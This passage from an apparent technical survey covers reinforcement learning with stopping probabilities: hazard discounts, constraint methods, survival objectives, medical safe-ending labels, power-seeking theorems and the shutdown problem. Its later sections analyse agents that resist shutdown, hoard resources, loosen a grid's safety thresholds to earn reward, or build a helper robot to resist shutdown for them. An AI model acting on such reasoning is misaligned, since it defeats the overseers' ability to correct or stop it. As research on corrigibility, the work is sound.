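The extension closest to a hazard model comes from Tennenholtz and colleagues. Imagine a passenger in a self-driving car who dislikes some of the things the car does but never says which. Each unwelcome action adds a hidden cost to a running total C, and at every step the passenger ends the ride with probability

$$\rho(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C-b)}}$$

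where b sets the probability for a passenger with no complaints. With b = 5, that passenger ends the ride at 0.7 per cent of steps. The figure rises to 12 per cent once C reaches 3, and to 50 per cent once it reaches 5.

The program estimates the hidden costs from the steps at which rides stopped and from those at which they did not, since every step without a stop is evidence that the total is still low. It then adds C to the state, because the same manoeuvre is riskier late in a bad ride, and uses the probability of not being stopped as the discount:

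$$Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + \bigl(1-\rho(C)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a',C')\right]$$

Here C′ is the total after the next action. Three networks estimate the costs, and the program uses the lowest estimate. This makes unfamiliar situations look safer than they may be, so the agent explores them.

In a driving game, the agent earned rewards for overtaking, and the simulated passenger, who disliked it when the car collected coins, could end the drive. The method's reward averaged 8.7 over five training runs, compared with 5.3 for a standard program that ignored these stops and 5.9 for one with a fixed penalty for each stop. In a second version, five people marked moments at which they would have ended the drive, and a model trained on the resulting 512 examples triggered the stops. The method then earned 8.3.

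Tennenholtz and colleagues also ran their program without the variable discount but with C still in the state. The reward fell from 8.7 to 6.9 in the first version of the game and from 8.3 to 5.9 in the second. It also fell in all four simplified Atari games they tried, most sharply in Breakout, from 8.2 to 0.5. In theory the state with C already contains everything the best policy needs, so the variable discount presumably helps by improving the value estimates. The result supports the idea, untested in Nanayakkara's sepsis study, that estimated stopping probabilities can help a learner even when they leave the objective unchanged.

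### Turning violations into stopping probabilities

The passenger actually ends rides, so a program can estimate how often. But a simulation doesn't stop when a robot exceeds a torque limit, so the designer has to choose the probability of ending. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on torques, contact forces, joint speeds and style of movement. Each violation has a probability δ of ending all further reward, although the simulation continues. For each limit, δ is proportional to the size of the violation relative to the largest recent one, up to a maximum the designer sets. The program uses the highest δ across all the limits.

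Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent violation exceeded it by 2, and the maximum probability is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 exceeds the limit by 0.5, a quarter of the largest violation, so δ is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. The program multiplies both the current reward and the value of everything that follows by 0.94.

The grading was essential. In one comparison, any violation ended the reward. In another, δ was still proportional to the violation, but every limit had a maximum probability of 1. The robot earned nothing in either case, probably because an untrained robot is always violating some limit and never gets far enough to learn what works. With graded limits and lower maxima for most of them, it earned 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With a more complicated penalty method, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the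 time. The real robot then got over stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79 per cent of attempts, again with torque violations 0.5 per cent of the time.

Measuring violations against the largest recent one causes trouble when a task has phases. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has to move during the approach and keep almost still during the grip. If violations of a speed limit reach 0.2 metres per second during the approach, a violation of 0.01 during the grip is only a twentieth of the largest. With a maximum δ of 0.25, that violation gets a δ of about 1 per cent, so the limit has almost no effect in the phase where precision matters most. The researchers replaced each such limit with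 two, a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The trained policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials.

### Stochastic decision horizons

These methods worked before anyone had said exactly which constrained problem they solve. Milosevic and colleagues supplied an answer under the name stochastic decision horizons. Let k(s,a) be the continuation probability that the designer assigns to action a in state s, equal to 1 if there is no violation and lower if there is one. The value of a policy satisfies

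$$Q(s,a) = k(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,k(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

The constant γ is needed again because a task with rewards at every step may never end, and without γ a robot that commits no violations would have an infinite value. The product γk is never above γ, so the contraction argument for a constant discount still applies.

To see what this equation optimises, draw a random step T, where T = t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Pay the agent only the reward of step T, and only if the process is still running after that step. The expected payment is

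$$(1-\gamma)\,V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_T \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{still running after step } T\}\right]$$

so maximising V maximises this payment. The constrained problem adds a condition, that the probability of still running after step T must be at least some level ρ. The reward and the condition depend on the same event, which is why one equation can represent both.

The condition is weaker than it may sound, because the base discount again gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is perfectly safe for 500 steps and then certain to stop still satisfies a 99 per cent survival condition, since T falls within those 500 steps with probability 0.993.

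### Why adding a constant to the reward matters

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent has two policies. The safe policy earns a reward of 0.4 per step and never violates a limit. The risky policy earns 0.9 per step, with a continuation probability of 0.9.

| | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0 | 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.26 |
| Value with 1 added to every reward | 1.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 14 | 1.71 / (1 − 0.81) = 9 |
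| Probability of still running after step T | 1 | 0.47 |

The risky policy is slightly better at first and much worse after the addition. This could not happen under a constant discount in a task that never ends, because adding 1 to every reward would raise every policy's value by the same 10. Here a policy collects the extra reward only while it survives. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant c changes the value to

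$$V_{r+c} = V_r + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr(\text{still running after step } T)$$

For the risky policy this gives 4.26 + 10 × 0.47, or about 9. The constant does not have to be large, because both policies are worth 4.5 at c = 0.05 and the safe one is worth more at any higher value.

The theorem also shows how to enforce the survival condition. The usual approach to a constrained problem is to add a multiple of the constrained quantity to the objective and adjust the multiplier until the condition holds. Here the multiplier is a constant added to the reward, so the learning algorithm stays the same. One multiplier is enough for any number of limits, because they all enter through k. With any fixed multiplier, however, the agent may accept a slightly lower chance of survival for a large enough gain in reward, which planners who rank probability before cost would not allow.

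A negative constant has the opposite effect. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, the safe policy is worth −6 and the risky one −0.47. An action with a continuation probability of zero would be worth 0, better than either, so the agent would look for the worst violation it could commit. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that ending an episode makes an agent cautious only if rewards stay positive, and that otherwise it tends to end the episode on purpose. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same stopping probabilities as *CaT*, therefore adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero. The size of this bonus also determines how much the agent will give up to survive.

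At the other extreme, the constant is the whole reward. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising reward and staying alive are then the same goal. Their example is a cart that earns a point for every step it keeps a pole balanced. They tested their method only on this task.

### What happens after a violation

Since nothing physically stops, one has to decide how to count the agent's later actions. Milosevic and colleagues consider two options. In the absorbing-state version, the process enters a state in which the agent makes no more decisions. In virtual termination, the agent keeps acting but receives no more reward.

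The absorbing-state and virtual-termination versions give the same expected task reward. They differ in how they treat a second term that many modern algorithms include, a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which keeps the agent exploring or prevents sudden changes. With absorbing states, the penalty shrinks along with the chance of survival, as the reward does, while with virtual termination it continues at the ordinary discount. Milosevic and colleagues built AS-SAC for absorbing states by modifying the standard soft actor-critic algorithm, and VT-MPO for virtual termination by modifying maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO).

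In the absorbing-state version, a constant again causes a problem. If the reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, the charge includes a fixed amount per decision, the logarithm of the number of actions. Soft actor-critic normally leaves this amount out. That is harmless when the discount is constant, but in the absorbing-state version the expected number of decisions depends on the policy, so the omission can change which policy is best. Milosevic and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where one action earns 0.4 and continues the episode and the other earns nothing and ends it. With γ = 0.9, the best policy continues with probability 0.71 if the fixed amount is included and 0.98 if it is not. In their experiments, leaving it out substantially reduced the reward on only one of eight tasks, and results on that task varied widely between runs.

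### Survival compared with total cost

Engineers often state safety requirements as a budget, such as an average total cost of at most 25 per episode. A survival condition looks similar, particularly with the continuation model that Milosevic and colleagues use,

$$k(s,a) = e^{-\lambda \times \text{violation}}$$

where λ sets the strictness. Multiplied along a run, these factors give e to the power of −λ times the total violation, so the survival probability does depend on the total. But it does not determine the average total.

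Suppose λ = 0.2 and two policies commit violations only on the first step. The first always commits a violation of 1, so its survival probability is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. The second commits no violation 82 per cent of the time and a violation of 100 the rest of the time, so its survival probability is also about 0.82, but its average violation is about 18 times as large. If the rare violation were 1,000 instead, the average would rise tenfold and the survival probability would hardly change.

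This happens because a violation can take away no more than the rest of the run. Once one has brought the continuation probability close to zero, making it worse barely increases the penalty. That is correct for death, which can happen only once, but wrong for fuel use or radiation exposure, where every extra unit matters as much as the first.

Whether an action fits a budget also depends on how much has already been spent. A detour may be fine with 10 litres of fuel left but not with one, yet k(s,a) is the same in both cases unless the state includes the fuel level. Tennenholtz and colleagues could model an overseer with a memory because they put the running total in the state.

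Limits that apply at every step sometimes suit a task better than a budget does. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that a budget would let their spacecraft exceed the force limit at the moment of impact and make up for it afterwards, by which time the impact may already have broken the debris or knocked it away.

The two criteria agree in the special case where the total violation at the random step T follows an exponential distribution. The mean then determines the whole distribution, and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λ × mean). With λ = 0.2, a survival probability of 0.8 corresponds to a mean total violation of 1.25. Milosevic and colleagues suggest checking for this distribution before using survival in place of a budget.

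### Teaching simulated bodies to walk

Their main experiment used three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward at each time step was 1 minus a measure of muscular effort. Without limits, the best policy would be not to walk. The limits required a speed between about 1.1 and 1.3 metres per second and restricted the force on the ground, the strain on the joints and the number of muscles active at once. Training lasted 100 million steps, with λ rising from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million.

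Milosevic and colleagues compared VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation, an established method that adjusts the weight of effort in the reward throughout training. The table shows how closely the walking matched recordings of healthy people at each method's best point, averaged over three training runs.

| Body | VT-MPO | Reached after | Effort Weight Adaptation | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
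| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 4 million steps | 75.8% | 20 million steps |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 31 million steps | 69.3% | 41 million steps |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 21 million steps | 64.6% | 90 million steps |

The two methods produced about equally good walking, and VT-MPO's results varied less between runs. Milosevic and colleagues caution against reading the step counts as learning speeds, because neither method trains on the match with human walking, and that match can peak early and then decline. They had also searched extensively for the limits that gave the best match, so a new body would need a new search. VT-MPO's ground forces were more realistic than its competitor's, but its ankle movements were less realistic, probably because of the limit on ground force. The simulated feet lack soft tissue, so they may have been able to stay within the limit only by landing on the toes.

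The reward contains a constant of 1, so it already favours survival. To find out whether the agent could survive better if it ignored effort, Milosevic and colleagues trained a second agent on the 22-muscle body to maximise survival alone.

| | Reward of 1 minus effort | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability, measured in test runs | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Survival probability, estimated by the network | 0.598 | 0.596 |
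| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Average violation per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length, out of 1,000 steps | 922 | 935 |

The second agent survived no better, earned less and violated the limits more. An agent that succeeded in maximising survival would survive at least as well as any other, so the result reflects the difficulty of the optimisation more than the highest survival possible. It suggests that the constant already provided most of the incentive the learner could use. The two agents also show in practice that similar survival can occur with different amounts of violation.

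A survival probability of 0.69 is the chance that the designer's imaginary process is still running after a random time that averages about 2.5 seconds. It does not mean that the body fell over in 31 per cent of runs, and it would change with λ even if the walking stayed the same. The network's estimates are also about 9 percentage points too low, so a program that used them to enforce a minimum survival probability would be stricter than the designer intended.

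### Safety Gymnasium

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated robot tasks with a cost budget. A robot accumulates cost by moving too fast or touching hazards, and its total per episode must average no more than 25. Milosevic and colleagues used eight of the tasks to test how well a survival criterion can replace a budget. Some rewards were negative, so they added 0.1 to every reward during training. The table shows reward and cost after a million steps, averaged over five runs. C-TRPO is designed for budgets, and the last column shows MPO without any constraint.

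| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | C-TRPO | MPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 829 / 1.3 | 2779 / 0.4 | 1634 / 22.3 | 1136 / 254 |
| HalfCheetah | 2021 / 1.6 | 2608 / 0.2 | 1363 / 17.4 | 8654 / 979 |
| Humanoid | 2683 / 0.3 | 5549 / 0.0 | 857 / 6.3 | 2395 / 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1293 / 0.2 | 681 / 3.5 | 1364 / 8.4 | 1643 / 410 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.0 / 7.3 | 26.6 / 22.6 | 1.4 / 24.5 | 1.1 / 10.8 |
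| PointPush | 1.8 / 13.4 | −0.3 / 80.7 | 0.2 / 25.7 | 6.3 / 36.3 |
| PointGoal | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 | 8.8 / 28.8 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| CarButton | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 | −0.5 / 32.1 | 26.0 / 250 |

VT-MPO stayed within the cost limit on six tasks and AS-SAC on five. On the first four tasks, where the robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, both kept the cost close to zero, and AS-SAC often earned far more reward than C-TRPO. On PointGoal and CarButton, where the robot must find its way among hazards, neither had a lower cost than the unconstrained program. C-TRPO also exceeded the cost limit on both, but by much less.

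More training helped on PointGoal. After three million steps, AS-SAC's cost was 23.3, within the limit, with a reward of 18.1, while VT-MPO still exceeded the limit at 30.3. AS-SAC also met the limit on CarButton by then, but its reward was −1.6, so it had stopped doing the task. Changing the strictness did not produce a compromise between reward and cost. With λ fixed at 0.005, AS-SAC got a reward of 11.3 on CarButton at a cost of 232. With λ fixed at 0.1, both were zero.

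The exponential pattern explains part of this. Milosevic and colleagues measured how violations accumulated under an unconstrained policy and found that Ant and HalfCheetah, where the method worked well, roughly fit the pattern. The curve for CarButton has the expected shape but the wrong height, which implies that only about a fifth of runs had any violation by the random step and that those runs had many, much like the second policy in the example with equal survival. However, the check does not reliably predict results. RacecarCircle also failed it, yet both algorithms met the limit there. For three other tasks, violations were too rare for the check to be informative.

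### Discouraged actions are still possible

None of these methods forbids an action. Suppose again that γ is 0.9 and the safe policy is worth 4.0. An action with a continuation probability of 0.5, after which the agent returns to the safe policy, is worth half its own reward plus 1.8 (0.9 × 0.5 × 4.0). The agent will take it whenever that reward is above 4.4, even though the designer has marked the action as a serious violation. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method offers no guarantee for single actions or states. Where one is necessary, they recommend adding a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions, or using such a mechanism instead.

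Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their spacecraft could have grabbed the debris from a distance and pulled it in instead of flying up to it. A penalty would only have discouraged this, so they multiplied every command to the arms by a factor that is close to zero until the debris is near, which keeps the arms almost still before then whatever the policy commands.

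## Defining the safe ending, and what the objective leaves out

Maximising the probability of a safe ending removes the need to choose intermediate rewards, but someone still has to decide which endings are safe. Nanayakkara used release from intensive care, which the database records, and gave it a value of 1 regardless of the patient's condition.

### Release as a substitute for recovery

Some patients leave intensive care alive and die on an ordinary ward days later. Nanayakkara excluded these patients, which avoids having to decide whether their stays ended safely but overstates the chances of recovery in the remaining records. Suppose that of 100 patients in the same state, 60 will leave the unit and recover, 20 will leave and die on the ward, and 20 will die in the unit. Excluding the ward deaths raises the apparent recovery rate from 60% to 75%.

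| Treatment of the ward deaths | Apparent safe-ending probability |
|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe endings | 60/100 = 60% |
| Count them as safe endings | 80/100 = 80% |
| Leave them out | 60/80 = 75% |

The 75 per cent describes a group that no doctor could identify at the bedside, because membership depends on what happens after release.

The label can also change which treatment looks best. Suppose 92 per cent of patients leave the unit alive under treatment A, and 10 per cent of those die on the ward. Under treatment B, 90 per cent leave alive and 3 per cent of those die on the ward. About 87 per cent of patients survive under B, compared with 83 per cent under A, but a program that maximises releases from the unit will choose A.

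In the sepsis study, the program could choose only doses of fluids and vasopressors, which limited its influence on the label. If it could also have chosen to discharge patients, that action would have had a value of exactly 1 in every state, and the best policy would have been to discharge every patient on arrival.

Nanayakkara acknowledges that survivors of sepsis differ in their later health, and suggests that the objective may need to account for their condition or life expectancy at release. The survival recursion can include this by replacing the value of 1 at release with g(s), the probability that a patient released in condition s is alive a year later. The value of an action is then the probability that the patient leaves the unit and is alive a year later. But to estimate g(s), the hospital would need follow-up records and a second model, trained on patients whom doctors considered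 ready to leave. Its estimates would probably be too high for patients whom a program released earlier than doctors would have.

The problem gets worse as the agent gains more ways to affect the recorded outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns more reward for fewer outages. Most outages happen because the system cuts the power as a protective measure when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore earn more reward by loosening the thresholds, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

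### A bounded objective without a bound on effort

Even a perfect label for the patient's outcome would leave everything else out of the objective. A policy with a safe-ending probability of 0.995 ranks above one with 0.990, even if the higher-ranked policy takes every nurse away from the other patients.

An agent that maximises a probability can keep trying to raise it even when it is close to the limit of 1. Suppose a delivery robot fails 1 per cent of the time, and each backup robot it takes along halves the risk. Its success probability rises from 0.990 to 0.995 with one backup and to 0.9975 with two. Each further backup raises it again, though never to 1, so the agent will take all the robots it can get.

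Ranking policies first by probability and then by penalty does not help, because the penalty only breaks ties and there are none. Subtracting a penalty for each backup from the probability does limit the number of backups. If the penalty is 0.001, the third backup is worth adding because it raises the probability by 0.00125, but the fourth raises it by only 0.0006. The designer must then identify everything that matters and assign it a penalty, and anything left out still carries none. Constraints have the same weakness, whether they are strict limits or reduce the continuation probability. For example, a limit on the number of robots does not stop those robots from pushing pedestrians aside.

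Another reply is to give the agent a target probability to reach instead of one to maximise. With a target of 0.99, the robot has no reason to take a backup, but it also has no reason to refuse 50 of them, since taking them meets the target too. Choosing the acceptable policy with the smallest drawbacks would again require a list of those drawbacks. The target must also be achievable. If the best possible treatment saves 92 per cent of patients, an agent with a target of 99 per cent can never meet it.

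Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, limits harm without needing a list of harms to avoid. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the treatments doctors choose, and picks at random from the tenth of it that scores best on the objective. No course of action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected amount of any harm is at most ten times its ordinary level. If ordinary behaviour carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, this bound allows a risk of up to 10 per cent. The agent also cannot discover a treatment that doctors never use.

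### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund and colleagues tried to calculate how detailed a label would need to be to solve these problems. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, as the safe-ending probability does, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the stated objective exactly.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The higher one is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little damage. The lower baseline is the best result a highly capable agent can achieve for the designer when it maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines. To stay at or above V†, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information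 about what the designer wants:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D\left(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, V_{\text{low}}\right)$$

V_low is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results there. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V_low. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A capable agent trying to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. Any particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes.

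If V† is 0.5 and V_low is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photograph. That is far more than is needed to write "left the unit alive", but it is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount is prohibitive by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the objective might need millions or billions of them. These figures do not come from the theorem, and D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

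The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one death is bad gives no information about any other death. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If all the ways a patient can recover form one group, a capable agent can nearly always reach it, and the bound falls to a few bits. One objection is that these recoveries differ in value, because some badly harm other people. The disagreement is therefore about how much a simple label can capture of what people care about.

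The bound is much weaker for a program that chooses among nine combinations of drugs. Such a program could harm patients by maximising the wrong objective, but it could do little else, so the two baselines are closer together.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of objective and penalty strength does better than those policies, provided the policies are not all equally good. The proof does not show how to find the right strength. The theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance, so a designer who keeps correcting the objective as the agent acts may need to specify less at the start.

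### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Things that the objective ignores can still be useful to the agent, as the backup robots were. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how common this is across reward functions in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. They say an action tends to be optimal if it is best under at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative.

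Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states with different rewards, and one of those states is shutdown. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six ways to assign the rewards. With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown, it gets the highest reward in one case out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount of 1. Such agents tend not to settle in any particular state, so they tend to avoid entering terminal states, which they cannot leave.

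For discounts close to 1, the theory is less complete. Turner and colleagues define power as the average value an agent could achieve across many reward functions. They prove that an action that leads to strictly more power at a discount of 1 also does so at discounts sufficiently close to 1, but they leave open whether optimal policies have the same tendencies at those discounts. An action that leads to more power also isn't always optimal, and in one of their examples it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions.

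Their framework can express the safe-ending probability exactly as an average reward. An agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever, so the average equals this probability when safe endings have a reward of 1 and all other states have a reward of 0. But an agent with this objective heads for a terminal state, while most reassignments of the rewards would make it avoid that state. Some reassignments would reward keeping the patient in the unit forever, which no designer would choose. Counting reassignments therefore does not predict what an agent with one known objective will do.

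For a fixed objective, the Bellman equation implies that an additional option can never lower the best achievable probability of a safe ending. It also implies that the agent will take resources if they raise its probability of a safe ending, and will avoid any ending with a value of 0 if it has a better alternative. How dangerous this is depends on the agent's options. The delivery robot can commandeer other robots, while the sepsis program can only change doses.

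Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments and do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems establish too weak a claim to support the usual argument for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to the idea that power is useful for many goals, but proves that this idea leaves many options unranked, so in many situations it does not help predict an agent's behaviour.

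### The value of being switched off

If an operator can switch the agent off, shutdown is another ending and needs a value. Call it u, and suppose that continuing is worth 0.9 and that shutdown has probability q. The agent's overall value is

$$q\,u + (1-q) \times 0.9 = 0.9 + q\,(u - 0.9)$$

If u is below 0.9, the agent gains by making shutdown less likely. With u = 0, reducing q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the value from 0.45 to 0.81. Even if resisting damaged the task and lowered the value of continuing to 0.6, the agent would still resist, because it would get 0.54 instead of 0.45. If u is above 0.9, the agent gains by causing its own shutdown. It is indifferent only when u is exactly 0.9, the value of continuing, and that value changes from state to state. If it rises to 0.95 after a good hour, an agent with u fixed at 0.9 would resist shutdown.

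Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent reliably prevents shutdown if it prefers what happens without shutdown, and reliably causes shutdown if it prefers what happens with it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. The safe-ending objective satisfies this assumption because it gives value only to the ending. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to the theorem involve rejecting this assumption, and gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when asked. A designer can likewise penalise tampering itself, but the penalty is one more thing to specify.

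In intensive care, a natural value for u is the patient's survival probability under the doctors' care, because the doctors take over if staff switch off a treatment program. If the program estimates a survival probability of 0.90 under its own policy and 0.85 under the doctors', its objective would favour resisting shutdown, provided any of its actions made that possible. But the 0.90 may be an overestimate, and staff have most reason to switch the program off when its estimates are wrong.

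One proposal, utility indifference, keeps u equal to the value of continuing in every state. A survival program could do this by leaving steps that end in shutdown out of its data and its hazard. The agent then has no reason to resist or seek shutdown. But Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that it also acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep the button working. They also object to setting u so high that the agent wants to stop, because it might misbehave to make people switch it off, or do serious harm to ensure that nobody could switch it on again.

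### Neutrality about the time of shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has preferences between runs in which shutdown comes at the same time, but none between runs in which it comes at different times. When it has no preference, it chooses at random, and it continues to do so however much better one of the runs becomes. No value of u can produce this behaviour, because an agent that compares numbers will choose the better run as soon as an improvement breaks a tie.

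Thornley makes some further assumptions about competent agents and derives a property called neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another. The main assumption is like expecting that someone who is happy to let a spinning wheel choose their ice cream flavour will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

Suppose the agent from the previous example can resist shutdown at a small cost to its task, and shutdown has a value of 0.

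| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value if shutdown comes | 0 | 0 |
| Safe-ending probability if it does not | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Overall safe-ending probability | 0.45 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximises the overall probability will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time, including never. Resisting is no better in one case and slightly worse in the other, so the agent allows shutdown.

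Only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown in this scheme. A crash or a patient's death is an ordinary bad outcome, so a robot that is neutral about shutdown will still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. An agent can therefore be neutral about shutdown while maximising the probability of a safe ending in other respects.

Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training for this in small grids, where agents collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. The agent plays each grid 64 times in a row without knowing which attempt it is on. The reward for a coin shrinks if the agent has often chosen the same run length, and grows if it has rarely chosen it. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the agent has chosen the long run six times and the short one twice. On the ninth attempt, the program multiplies rewards by 0.81 in a long run and by 1.23 in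 a short one. The best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as possible either way.

In the main grid, the trained agents scored 0.99 on a measure of randomness between run lengths, where 1 is an even split. Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0.20 because they nearly always pressed the button. The new training reduced the share of available coins collected only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.90. However, these grids were deterministic, so the experiment tested whether agents choose randomly between run lengths, not whether they would give up reward to change the probability of shutdown. Inferring the second from the first still depends on the argument about competent agents.

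Thornley also discusses several cases in which neutral agents behave badly. In one, an agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of shutdown. If it avoids shutdown, it earns another $100. A neutral agent steals, because it then has $1 more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley replies that people can switch the agent off and retrain it to care about theft. This is less reassuring in medicine, where retraining comes too late to help the first patient harmed.

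Neutrality may also fail to rule out resistance when escaping shutdown is evidence of something else. Suppose an agent that resists and stays on would conclude that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips, but would expect to make only three if it stayed on without resisting. Resisting is then better if no early shutdown occurs, so neutrality does not rule it out. Thornley expects such cases to matter little, partly because escaping shutdown with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

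A neutral agent may also make arrangements before it knows how valuable continuing will be. In one example, it can build a second robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if a coin toss promises high earnings later. The long runs then include more of the high-earning cases, which raises their average value from 2.5 to 3.3. This gives the agent a reason to build the robot, even though it would not resist shutdown itself after the toss. If the robot costs enough to build, the incentive disappears.

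Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The small loss of coins in the grids is evidence against this claim, but it is weak evidence about agents with harder tasks.
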